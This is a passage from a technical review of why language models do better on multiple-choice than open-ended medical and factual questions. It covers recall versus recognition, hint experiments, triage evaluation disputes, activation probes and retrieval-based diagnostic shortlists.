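| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

The leading models in the study had encoded nearly all the facts tested, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

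The definitions exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a model needs only one success out of two to count as encoding a fact but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. GPT-5 passed all four questions on about 65% of the facts it had encoded. It passed the two direct questions on 82.9% of them, so about half of the shortfall comes from also requiring the reverse questions.

Those reverse questions are the best evidence in the study that options reveal knowledge. When GPT-5 had to write the answer, it recalled 74% of its encoded facts in the reverse direction, nine percentage points less than in the direct one. With four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. If the models had never learned the link from Paterson to his band, they should have struggled with reverse questions in both formats.

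In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These facts need no chain of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model find what it has stored. This could explain why, in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the models that cut their written reasoning most when given no answer options also lost the most accuracy.

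### Supplying only the first token

A list of options contains the whole answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (October 2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave models a much smaller hint. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English general-knowledge questions. For the main results, they kept only questions whose answer has at least two tokens, so the hint never gave away the full answer.

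This single token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40–50% for all but the three weakest models. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, so starting the reply with just any token does not help.

A hint can help a model guess an answer it doesn't know by narrowing the possibilities. Someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well say "Paris" on hearing that it starts with P. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct hints with equally informative wrong ones. They selected questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely openings, and paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place. Within each pair, they matched the correct and wrong first tokens on the probability the model had assigned them beforehand, to within a factor of about 2.7. They then tested each question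 with its own answer's first token in one trial and its partner's in another, so every token served as the correct hint for one question and the wrong hint for the other.

Models followed both kinds of hint. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 74% of questions after a correct start and on 78% after a wrong one. But the four models in this test continued more confidently after the correct start on 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected of a model with no relevant knowledge.

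The guessing formula gives a rough estimate of how often the models recognised the correct start. If a model recognises it on a share $r$ of questions and is at chance on the rest, then $r + (1-r)/2$ equals 0.60 for the weakest result and 0.667 for the strongest. The models therefore seem to recognise an answer they had not considered on 20% to 33% of these questions. That is well below the share of errors that the hint corrects, so some of the remaining corrections must come from the information in the hint.

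The models could not find a correct start to an answer even though they could recognise one. The researchers started Llama 3.1 8B's answers with each of 36 different characters and had the model score the resulting candidates. For two-thirds of the questions, at least one candidate was correct, but the model usually scored its original wrong answer higher. An examiner's four options often leave out that wrong answer, which helps the model choose the right answer even if it knows that answer only weakly.

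### Learning to recognise before learning to recall

The studies so far examine existing facts, and nobody outside the developers can trace how the models encountered them in training. In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre instead invented 150 facts, 25 of them medical, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each fact and regularly checked whether the models could generate the answer and whether they could verify it by accepting the true answer and rejecting a false one.

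Every model learned to verify the answer before it learned to generate it. For a time, the models could reliably judge statements about Hoibalbali but could not name it when asked for the cure. More training closed this gap in most of them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to generate the answer collapsed, while their ability to verify it declined much more slowly.

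This supports the recall view, since the models could only have learned these facts from the paraphrases. It also suggests that a fact a model can recognise but not recall may be weakly learned, rather than fully learned but inaccessible. Calderon and colleagues' finding that rare facts are the hardest to recall fits either explanation.

Commercial models show the same gap on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games played around 2013, and it got half of them right. When they proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%, compared with 50% for random guessing. By the same formula as before, the model could tell correct scores from wrong ones for about 68% of the games, 18 percentage points more than it could answer without a proposed score.

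Training on medical exam questions can widen the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice accuracy. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA and then tested it on general trivia. Its open-ended accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions hardly changed. Of 300 newly wrong answers they examined, 77.3% failed because of their format or length, as the marking required an exact match with the reference. When the model was first shown four worked examples, it answered 90% of the 300 questions correctly. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model phrased its answers rather than a loss of recall.

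### What partial knowledge can achieve

The main objection to the recall view is that choosing correctly among four options takes much less knowledge than answering unaided. Suppose that, under the ranking definition, the correct diagnosis outranks a share $\kappa$ of all the wrong ones, and an examiner picks three of the wrong ones at random as distractors. The model chooses correctly if the correct diagnosis outranks all three, which has a probability of about $\kappa^3$.

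With $\kappa = 0.9$, the model would succeed 73% of the time, but about 130 of the 1,300 or so diagnoses in the family-medicine classification would wrongly rank above the right one. It would be wrong to say that such a model knew the diagnosis but failed to recall it. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models correctly answered 64% of the questions they had failed without options, which would require a $\kappa$ of only 0.86 if the distractors were drawn at random. Examiners choose more tempting distractors than that, so the models' $\kappa$ must have been higher, but by an unknown amount.

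Answer options can also help a model that has never stored the fact, as Griot and colleagues' exam on an invented organ showed. Calderon and colleagues' questions also have weak distractors. One of their reverse questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is "Friends Again", which a reader who has never heard of any of the bands can rule out. This weakens the comparison between recalling and recognising reverse answers, though many questions would need distractors this weak to explain the result across 13 models.

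Medical educators raise the same objection about students. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* quotes Sam and colleagues, who argue that practice with past questions teaches students to rule out distractors without improving their ability to diagnose patients.

A different marking rule can measure partial knowledge directly. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) asked 31 models to list every wrong option. Under this rule, a model scores the share of distractors it eliminates, or zero if it eliminates the correct answer. For the thyroid patient, a model that can rule out panic disorder and phaeochromocytoma but not subacute thyroiditis would score two-thirds. Ordinary marking would give it one or zero, depending on its guess. The rule changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did, so the two scores measure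 partly different abilities. A low elimination score can also reflect caution, as with the Llama 3.1 models, which tended not to rule options out.

To address the objection, researchers can present the correct answer alongside plausible wrong ones, compare a correct hint with an equally informative wrong hint, or sample many answers to see whether the model ever produces the correct one without help.

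| Study | Wrong answers to beat | Hint matched for information | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | No | 1,000 short answers |
| Calderon and colleagues | Three of the same type | No | Eight answers per question |
| Sok and colleagues | One start of the same type and similar probability | Yes | 16 reasoned answers |
| Davidson and colleagues | One altered answer | No | No |

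Testing with plausible wrong answers matters because accepting the correct answer proves little if the model would accept the wrong ones too. When Davidson and colleagues taught their models a new answer to replace an old one, the models stopped generating the old answer but still verified both as correct. Similarly, commercial models tested on pop charts were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A model may therefore recognise that an answer is related to the question without knowing which of several related answers is right. In medicine, it might accept a treatment that newer guidelines have replaced.

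Repeated sampling gives the recall view its most direct support because it involves no hint. In Sok and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning on 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The hint therefore tended to help on questions the model could sometimes answer without it. With 16 attempts, however, some right answers could be lucky guesses, and the model would still need a way to identify the correct attempt.

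Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 failures do not contradict this, because their models gave short answers without reasoning. The models might have produced some of the missing facts if they had reasoned first. Calderon and colleagues similarly suggest that knowledge that appears hidden may need the right context to bring it out.

### From stored facts to diagnoses

None of these four studies used patient cases. The closest are Davidson and colleagues' invented cures, but a single sentence states each cure in full. Because no sentence in a model's training data states that this 38-year-old woman has Graves' disease, the model has to recall which diseases produce her symptoms, weigh the findings and choose a diagnosis.

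The evidence from general facts probably carries over quite well to the first of these steps. Textbooks tend to describe a disease and then list its signs, while a diagnostic question gives the signs and asks for the disease. Diagnosis is therefore a reverse question, whose answer is harder for models to recall but no harder to recognise. Rare diseases would add the difficulty that Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts. Both points extrapolate from findings about Wikipedia facts, which Calderon and colleagues caution may not generalise to other sources.

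*EarlyDx* (2026) tests how well models can write the diagnoses of emergency-department patients from their notes, and separates diagnoses named in the notes from those the notes only support. Models without special training for the task found 37–65% of the named diagnoses. Of the rest, general models found 9–31% and medical models found 3–6%. Copying a name from the notes requires neither recall nor inference, so the drop could come from a failure of either.

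*MedReaMM* (2026) tries to measure separately a model's knowledge of diseases, its understanding of medical images and its ability to combine evidence. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 79.8 on image understanding, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.9, but 59.7 on disease knowledge and only 38.9 on diagnosis. The paper attributes the poor diagnoses to the gap in disease knowledge, which would leave the model with less to recall.

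Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) claim in *CLExEval* to have found hidden knowledge in diagnosis itself. They prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more clues each time. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 92.5% when its best result across the versions was counted, but it often missed the diagnosis in long, detailed versions, sometimes after naming it in its reasoning. The researchers infer that the model knew the diagnosis but failed to retrieve it. The 92.5% is a generous estimate of what the model knew, because taking the best of several results rewards luck and the fullest version of a case could still contain the name of the diagnosis. When a model names the right disease in its reasoning but answers with another, it has already recalled the name, so the problem is in choosing the answer.

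*DiagnosisArena* is a better test because its distractors include the models' own mistakes. When given options, o1 correctly answered 45% of the cases it had failed without them. Allowing for blind guessing lowers this to about 27%. Recall failure may explain many of these, but o1 could also have found the answer by checking each option against the case.

The gap can also widen for a reason unrelated to recall. In Sangwon and colleagues' neurosurgery conversations, it grew by 20 points when GPT-4o could talk only to the patient. GPT-4o had answered most of the same questions unaided from the full written case, so in the conversations it lacked findings that better recall would not have supplied.

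## The view that choosing is itself the weak step

Answer options sometimes lead a model to make a mistake it would otherwise have avoided. A model that would have written "Graves' disease" may pick subacute thyroiditis when it sees both, and its multiple-choice score then understates its ability, as happens with negative cueing in students. On this view, the model already has the information it needs and goes wrong when it has to choose. If options cause more errors than they prevent, multiple-choice accuracy falls below open-ended accuracy and the format gap becomes negative.

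### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Much of the medical evidence concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with symptoms only and another with test results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for the emergency department now.

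The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses. Only four vignettes had D as their sole correct answer, and they covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test on stroke and three other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged that a single-letter answer cannot include the hedged advice an open conversation might produce.

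Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, used their own asthma case to test whether the lettered options caused the errors. They ran it 25 times in each format, lettered and free-text, on each of five leading models. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of the 25 lettered runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but all three recommended it in every free-text run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

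The researchers first concluded that natural conversation restores triage performance. They have since withdrawn that conclusion because a second experiment, with six models and the original 60 vignettes, gave the opposite result.

| Wording of the case | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, free text | Emergencies under-triaged, letter | Emergencies under-triaged, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% | 16.7% | 35.4% |
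| Rewritten in a patient's words | 84.4% | 78.7% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The asthma result did not carry over either. On the original asthma vignette without test results, the models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 lettered runs. When they answered the patient-style version in free text, the judges did not find that recommendation in any of 12 runs. The 25-run cells all repeat one case, written by language models under a physician's direction. They show that a format can completely reverse a model's answer to a case, but not how often this happens.

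It is also unclear how much the advice itself changed. The LLM judges scored every under-triaged free-text emergency as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they could not take one. The judges often scored this as C, but the same models always chose D when they had to pick a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that each format produces a separate response, so their design cannot distinguish a change in advice from a change in scoring.

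ChatGPT Health's explanations in the original study suggest that its asthma errors were not just mistakes in picking a letter. The explanations mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of poor ventilation, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The physician who reviewed the replication also did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for asthma. The 51.6% therefore gives little support to the claim that models identify the right level of care but pick the wrong letter.

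### The same case with and without letters

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues ran the 60 vignettes on three small open models, whose activations they could inspect. Both formats used the same clinical text, and the lettered version added only the instructions and the four options. Two LLM judges scored the free-text answers. In half the cases, either of two neighbouring levels of care counts as correct.

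| Model | Wording | Letter | Free text | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Patient's words | 55.0% | 71.7% | −16.7 |
| | Structured | 58.3% | 63.3% | −5.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Patient's words | 81.7% | 71.7% | +10.0 |
| | Structured | 81.7% | 73.3% | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Patient's words | 75.0% | 68.3% | +6.7 |
| | Structured | 75.0% | 70.0% | +5.0 |

Letters lowered the smallest model's accuracy and raised that of the other two. With 60 cases, a ten-point difference is only six cases, and only the two Gemma results in patients' words are statistically significant (p = 0.031 for each).

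Most of the changes were between neighbouring levels. When the cases were in patients' words, the 4B model got 14 right in free text that it had missed with letters, and missed four that it had got right with letters. In all 14, it had chosen B (a doctor within weeks) when C (a doctor within 24–48 hours) was acceptable. The 12B model missed six cases in free text that it had got right with letters, and got none right that it had missed with letters.

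### Preferring a letter or preferring its content

The 4B model might be biased toward the letter B. To test this, Fraile Navarro and colleagues reassigned the letters to the four recommendations in all 23 other ways, which gave 1,380 new prompts per model. A model biased toward a letter would keep choosing that letter, rather than the same recommendation, as the assignments changed.

All three models mostly kept their original recommendation when the options were shuffled, the 4B model in 64% of prompts and the other two in 80% and 83%. None kept its original letter more often than chance. Shuffling also raised the 4B model's accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its free-text score, while the other two lost two or three points. The standard lettering had therefore lowered the 4B model's accuracy by making it less likely to choose "within 24–48 hours", the recommendation it otherwise tended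 to make.

That is weak evidence of recovered ability, because "within 24–48 hours" is an acceptable answer for 38 of the 60 cases. A model that always gave that answer would score 63.3%. The 4B model beat that score in free text and got six of the eight cases where only B was correct, but it got none of the eight home-care cases. It missed all four clear emergencies, both in free text and when answering with letters. The shuffle shows that an answer key can hide a small model's usual recommendation, but it gives no evidence that the model recognised emergencies and then failed to choose them.

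### What a probe can and cannot show

The researchers also trained probes, like those of Gekhman and colleagues, to predict from the activations whether a case might need the emergency department. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random emergency above a random non-emergency. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. They probed each model while it read the vignette and again at the decision token, the last token before its answer.

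| Model | Vignette, letter | Vignette, free text | Decision token, letter | Decision token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the answer format affects the model mostly when it converts its reading of the case into an answer. They found that, in the lettered format, internal features responding to medical text were inactive at the decision token. In the two Gemma models, features that respond mainly to the answer instructions supplied over 91% of the measured push towards the letters.

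The probes do not explain the format gap, though. These models process text from left to right, so options that come after the vignette cannot change how the model represents it, which largely guarantees the close match in the first two columns. The signal also fades about as much before a free-text answer as before a letter, and it fades least in the 4B model, the only one that did worse with letters. Qwen3-8B's probe is at chance at the decision token, yet the model chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, so it must use information the probe did not detect. When the researchers altered the 4B model's format-related activations, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

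A similar mismatch appears without answer options. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had Qwen 2.5 7B write free-text advice on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%), although a probe on its activations detected them with an AUC of 0.982. If the activations contain information about hazards that the model leaves out of its advice, choosing among options cannot be the cause here.

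The make-up of the test set may have inflated the probe's AUC. Physicians invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that could only tell invented messages from real ones would reach an AUC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model's answers by changing its activations. Their best method fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of 65 correct detections into misses.

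The broadest evidence that models can encode the correct answer but choose another comes from outside medicine. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. They call the difference between the encoded answer and the chosen one the knowledge-prediction gap. The table gives some of their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, including its free-text accuracy where they measured it.

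| Test | Model's choice | Probe for the correct option | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 80.1% | 41.7% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8% | 50.3% | 91.6% |
| MMLU STEM (science exams) | 65.2% | 65.4% | not tested |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3% | 72.0% | not tested |

The probe gains a lot on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes, but nothing on PubMedQA, the only medical test, and almost nothing on most of the other knowledge tests. The same pattern holds for Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe gains 29.3 points on BBQ-Age and none on PubMedQA.

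A successful probe shows that a simple calculation on the activations can pick out the correct option, but not that the model performs that calculation. The probe also trains on correct answers from the same dataset, so it can learn what those answers tend to look like. In BBQ, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it for 13–27% of questions and the probes chose it for 38–51%, so part of the probes' advantage could come from learning that this option is often correct. The probes mostly failed to transfer to other datasets, which fits that explanation.

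Park and colleagues have evidence that the signal can affect answers. When they shifted Llama's activations to make its choice match the probe's, its TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.5%. Some of that gain may come from the correct answers used to train the probe.

Probes can also miss ability. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 91.6% in free text but 47.8% with options, a format gap of about −44 points. This is probably because it could work through the problem in free text but had to choose immediately when given options. The probe scored only 50.3% because the model had not yet worked out the answer.

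### Listing the diagnosis and then missing it

Doctors often list the plausible diagnoses, called the differential, before settling on one. *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two steps separately on 452 difficult published cases with scans, microscope images and laboratory results. In one task, models wrote a differential, and GPT-5 judged whether it contained the correct diagnosis. In the other, the models chose the final diagnosis from a set of options. Two senior physicians did both tasks on the 398 English cases.

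| | Correct diagnosis in own list | Correct diagnosis chosen from options | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 77.13% | 72.11% | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.92% | 64.57% | 20.4 |
| o3 | 86.15% | 64.07% | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.55% | 60.45% | 28.1 |

The models' lists contained the right answer more often than the physicians' did, but the models chose it less often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in weighing different kinds of evidence.

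A list earns credit if the diagnosis appears anywhere on it, so a long list has more chances than a single answer, and the drop does not measure the difference between formats. The wrong options also came from a differential that GPT-5 wrote, rather than from the models' own lists, and the researchers selected them for their closeness to the correct diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses from GPT-5 are probably harder for GPT-5.2 to reject than for a physician, and GPT-5 may also grade GPT-5.2's lists leniently. The physicians' small drop is still informative, because they faced the same options.

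Much of the models' difficulty was with the images. When experts' written findings replaced the images, GPT-5.2 chose correctly in 75.13% of cases, which removed about half of its drop in accuracy, and o3 chose correctly in 75.38%. Both scores were slightly above the physicians' score with the original material.

Better evidence of poor choosing comes from an experiment in which three small models were given only the images and test results, without the patient's history and examination findings. All three improved, which should rarely happen if a model uses its evidence well. Lingshu, a medical model, rose from 36.93% to 43.97%, and the other two gained 3.5 and 0.5 points.

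### Correct answers that the selector cannot use

Some systems generate several answers and have a separate program, the selector, pick one. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Correct but Unselectable* that a correct answer can be lost between generation and selection. It may break off early, lack the option letter the selector needs, or contain stray text from the instructions. They distinguish ordinary coverage from "selectable coverage", which counts a correct candidate only if it is in a form the selector can use.

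In such a system,

$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

The researchers wrote software that repairs candidates before they reach the selector, and tested it with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on two sets of difficult exam questions.

| Test | Candidates | Coverage | Selection accuracy | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Original | 19.2% | 29.0% | 5.6% |
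| | Repaired | 45.5% | 42.2% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Original | 40.7% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| | Repaired | 47.7% | 47.8% | 22.8% |

The GPQA gain is less impressive than it looks, because the repaired system still scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The original 5.6% mostly reflects answers that the software could not read. A simpler method, which forces the model to produce a valid answer, scored 29.8% in a later comparison, against 23.2% with repair.

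On MMLU-Pro, repair put the correct answer among the candidates more often, but the selector chose it less often when it was there, and end-to-end accuracy fell by 0.85 points. On one question, where the answer was J, three of the eight candidates had no readable letter, three gave A, one gave F and one gave J. A majority vote picked A, even though the correct candidate was readable.

Irrelevant wording can also change which answer a selector chooses. When Ma and colleagues changed only the phrase that introduces the final answer, about 10% of the eligible MMLU-Pro selections changed, with little effect on overall accuracy. The models are tiny and the questions are not specifically medical, so effects of this size may not carry over to diagnostic systems.

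### When the format gap turns negative

The earlier guessing arithmetic can also cover spoiled answers. With $p$ still the open-ended accuracy and $s$ the share of failures that options rescue, let $d$ be the share of correct answers that options spoil. Then

$$\text{format gap} = (1-p)\,s - p\,d,$$

which is negative when $d > s(1-p)/p$.

With patients' wording, Gemma 3 4B got 43 cases right in free text and 17 wrong. When given options, it got 14 of those 43 wrong and 4 of those 17 right, for a net loss of ten cases. The 12B model still got all of its free-text successes right when given options, and it also got 6 of its 17 free-text errors right.

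Medical exams rarely produce a negative gap because models get many questions wrong without options, and options can correct many of those answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models averaged 50.9% without options. At their rescue rate of 64%, options would have to turn more than 62% of the correct answers into wrong ones to make the gap negative. At the same rescue rate, 7% would be enough for a model that gets 90% right without options.

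Options are more likely to spoil a correct answer when they cut short the working that a question needs, as they probably did on GSM8K, or when neighbouring options are almost equally good, as in triage. Triage options also rescue few wrong answers, because the same four levels follow every case and so give no clue about the particular patient. They rescued 24% of the 4B model's failures and 35% of the 12B model's, close to the roughly 26% and 31% expected from blind guessing. If options rescue 25% of wrong answers, a model that gets 80% of cases right in free text will lose accuracy once they spoil more than about 6% of its correct answers.

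## The view that a system may narrow the field itself, using similar past cases

In most of the tests so far, someone who knew the answer wrote the options. A diagnostic system can instead draw up its own list before choosing a diagnosis. Developers of such systems argue that the narrowing is then part of the system's skill rather than help from the examiner. Their argument holds only if the score also includes patients whose correct diagnosis was missing from the list. It also doesn't establish how much of the skill comes from the language model.

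### From a new patient to a list

For the woman with Graves' disease, a system that works from similar past cases would go through six steps:

1. A program turns her record into a vector, a long row of numbers, in such a way that records with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. It compares her vector with those of past patients who already have a diagnosis, and retrieves the closest ones, say ten.
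3. It collects the diagnoses of those ten patients.
4. It merges different names for the same disease.
5. It shows the model her record and the merged list, with or without the past cases themselves.
6. The model chooses from the list or, if the rules allow, rejects it.

Suppose three of the ten patients had subacute thyroiditis, one had panic disorder and one had a toxic nodular goitre (lumps in the thyroid that overproduce its hormone). The other five had the same disease, which doctors recorded as "Graves' disease" twice, "Basedow's disease" twice and "diffuse toxic goitre" once. Merging these three names shortens the list from six entries to four, and the most common diagnosis changes from subacute thyroiditis to Graves' disease, with five of the ten patients. K is therefore the number of distinct diagnoses among the neighbours, which is often much smaller than the number of neighbours.

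*MultiDx*, which lists diseases from the few most similar past cases, comes close to this approach. Most of the systems with detailed measurements instead build their lists from a statistical model trained on past records, a network of medical events that tend to occur together, or the language model's own suggestions. Their results are still relevant because each system makes its list without access to the answer, then chooses from it in a later step.

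### The case for a self-made list

Doctors narrow the field in a similar way. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US physicians, who said they look for precedents in published case reports and ask colleagues when a patient falls outside the standard guidelines. This is common in surgery, internal medicine and oncology, and rare in emergency medicine.

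Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument mathematically in *EviCare*. Their system predicts which diagnoses a hospital patient will receive at the next visit. A statistical model trained on past records scores every diagnostic category, 285 in the smaller of their two datasets, and passes the K most probable to a language model. They argue that if the language model can consider only K candidates, the K most probable are the best to give it, and that seeing them reduces the uncertainty about the answer.

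The first claim is true if the statistical model's probabilities are right. The second needs a qualification, because the list comes from the patient's own record, which the language model can also read. A perfect reasoner who knew which diseases tend to occur together would learn nothing from the list. It can help only because it passes on what the statistical model learned from other patients, or because the language model makes poor use of the record. The defenders are right that neither case involves consulting an answer key.

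The largest gain comes from a system that writes its own candidates. Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, who work for John Snow Labs, the company that makes the underlying model, describe it in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026). The system extracts the facts of a case, searches the medical literature, has a 7-billion-parameter model propose about four diagnoses, and compares each with the facts. On 915 cases from *DiagnosisArena*, it scored 60.14%, while the same model answering in a single step scored 23.99%.

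The system's final answer must match one of its candidates, so its lists must have contained the correct diagnosis in at least 60% of cases. That is nearly as high as the 61.90% that o1 scored when it chose from the examiner's four options, which always included the right one. Bayeshi and colleagues attribute the 36-point gain to the workflow's design. The workflow also includes the literature search, a library of diagnostic hints and several extra rounds of reasoning, so the candidate list may account for only part of the gain.

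### Coverage times selection

The formula that Ma and colleagues applied to generated answers also applies to retrieved diagnoses:

$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

A model that must choose from the list is right only if the list contains the correct diagnosis and the model picks it. The table compares two invented systems.

| | 10 candidates | 40 candidates |
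|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 90% |
| Selection accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| End-to-end accuracy | 56% | 54% |
| Apparent accuracy if the evaluator inserts the answer | 80% | 60% |

For 20 patients in every hundred, the longer list includes a correct diagnosis that the shorter one missed, but the system is still slightly less accurate overall. To match its accuracy with the shorter list, it would need a selection accuracy of $0.56/0.90$, or about 62%.

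In the last row, an evaluator has added the correct diagnosis to every list that lacked it, perhaps so that every question has an answer. Coverage rises to 100% and the first system appears to score 80%, although it would be right for only 56% of real patients. Excluding the patients whose lists lacked the diagnosis has the same effect. Either method overstates accuracy by 24 percentage points for the short list and 6 for the long one, so it favours systems that often leave the correct diagnosis off their lists. A system that lists three candidates, with 50% coverage and 90% selection accuracy, would appear to be the best, although it would diagnose only 45% of patients correctly.

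In practice, the inflated figure may not equal the original selection accuracy. The inserted diagnosis may be easy to pick if the search found only irrelevant cases, because no other diagnosis on the list is plausible. But if the search failed because the patient is unusual, the model may also fail to recognise the diagnosis.

### Why longer lists help less than they seem to

Adding candidates to a list never lowers coverage, because the original candidates stay on it. It usually lowers selection accuracy, partly because the model may choose one of the added distractors, especially one that closely resembles the answer.

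Selection accuracy also falls because the patients added by a longer list are probably harder to diagnose. In the invented example, the short list covers 70 of every 100 patients, and the model diagnoses 56 of them correctly. The long list covers 20 more, whose diagnoses appeared only among the more distant neighbours. If the model got all 20 wrong and still got the original 56 right, its selection accuracy would be $56/90$, or 62%, even though no patient's result had changed. Only the last two points of the fall from 80% to 60% would then be due to the extra candidates misleading the model. To measure this distraction, an evaluator should compare the model's accuracy with each list on the 70 patients both cover.

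Zhang and colleagues tested lists of 30 to 90 candidates and found that accuracy peaked at 50. They suggest that shorter lists leave out true diagnoses and longer ones add noise, which is the trade-off in the formula.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, measured coverage at each stage of a system that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital notes. A search first picks candidates from more than 70,000 codes, a second program shortens the list, and GPT-4o decides which codes the note supports. Each note has several correct codes, so coverage here is the share of correct codes that remain on the list. Precision is the share of listed codes that are correct.

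| Stage | Codes per note | Correct codes still present | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 467 | 73.4% | 1% |
| Shortened list | 49 | 62% | 11% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 10 | 53% | 48% |

The system misses 47 of every 100 correct codes. The search loses about 27 of them, shortening the list loses 11, and GPT-4o loses only 9. GPT-4o mainly helps by rejecting wrong codes, which raises precision from 11% to 48%. The developers cap the list at 50 codes to save money on the final check, and they accept some lost coverage as a result.

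### How a shortlist caps the score

*Risk Horizons*, which predicts the diagnoses, procedures and medications of a patient's next hospital visit, compares its score with the best that any ranking of the candidates could achieve. The candidate lists contained 57.8% of the procedures that patients went on to have. Patients average about three procedures a visit, so a perfect ranking could fit the listed ones into its top ten, making 57.8% the highest possible score. The program that made the lists ranked 29.8% of the actual procedures in its top ten. Adding Meditron-70B, a medical language model, raised this to 38.9%.

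The paper concludes that ranking is now the main bottleneck, which fits its results for medications better than those for procedures. For procedures, the candidate list caused more misses than the ranking did. The list missed 42 of every 100 true procedures, and the ranking lost another 19. For medications, the first 40 candidates included 89.6% of the true ones, but the best final score was 60.2%. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because patients average 13 medications and only ten predictions count.

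The quality of the list strongly affected accuracy. When Llama 3.3 70B ranked a generic list of the 80 most frequent events, it placed 16.4% of the true events in its top ten, averaged over the three categories. When it ranked the patient-specific lists, it placed 42.5% there. The list-making program reached 35.7% without any language model, so the model added about seven points.

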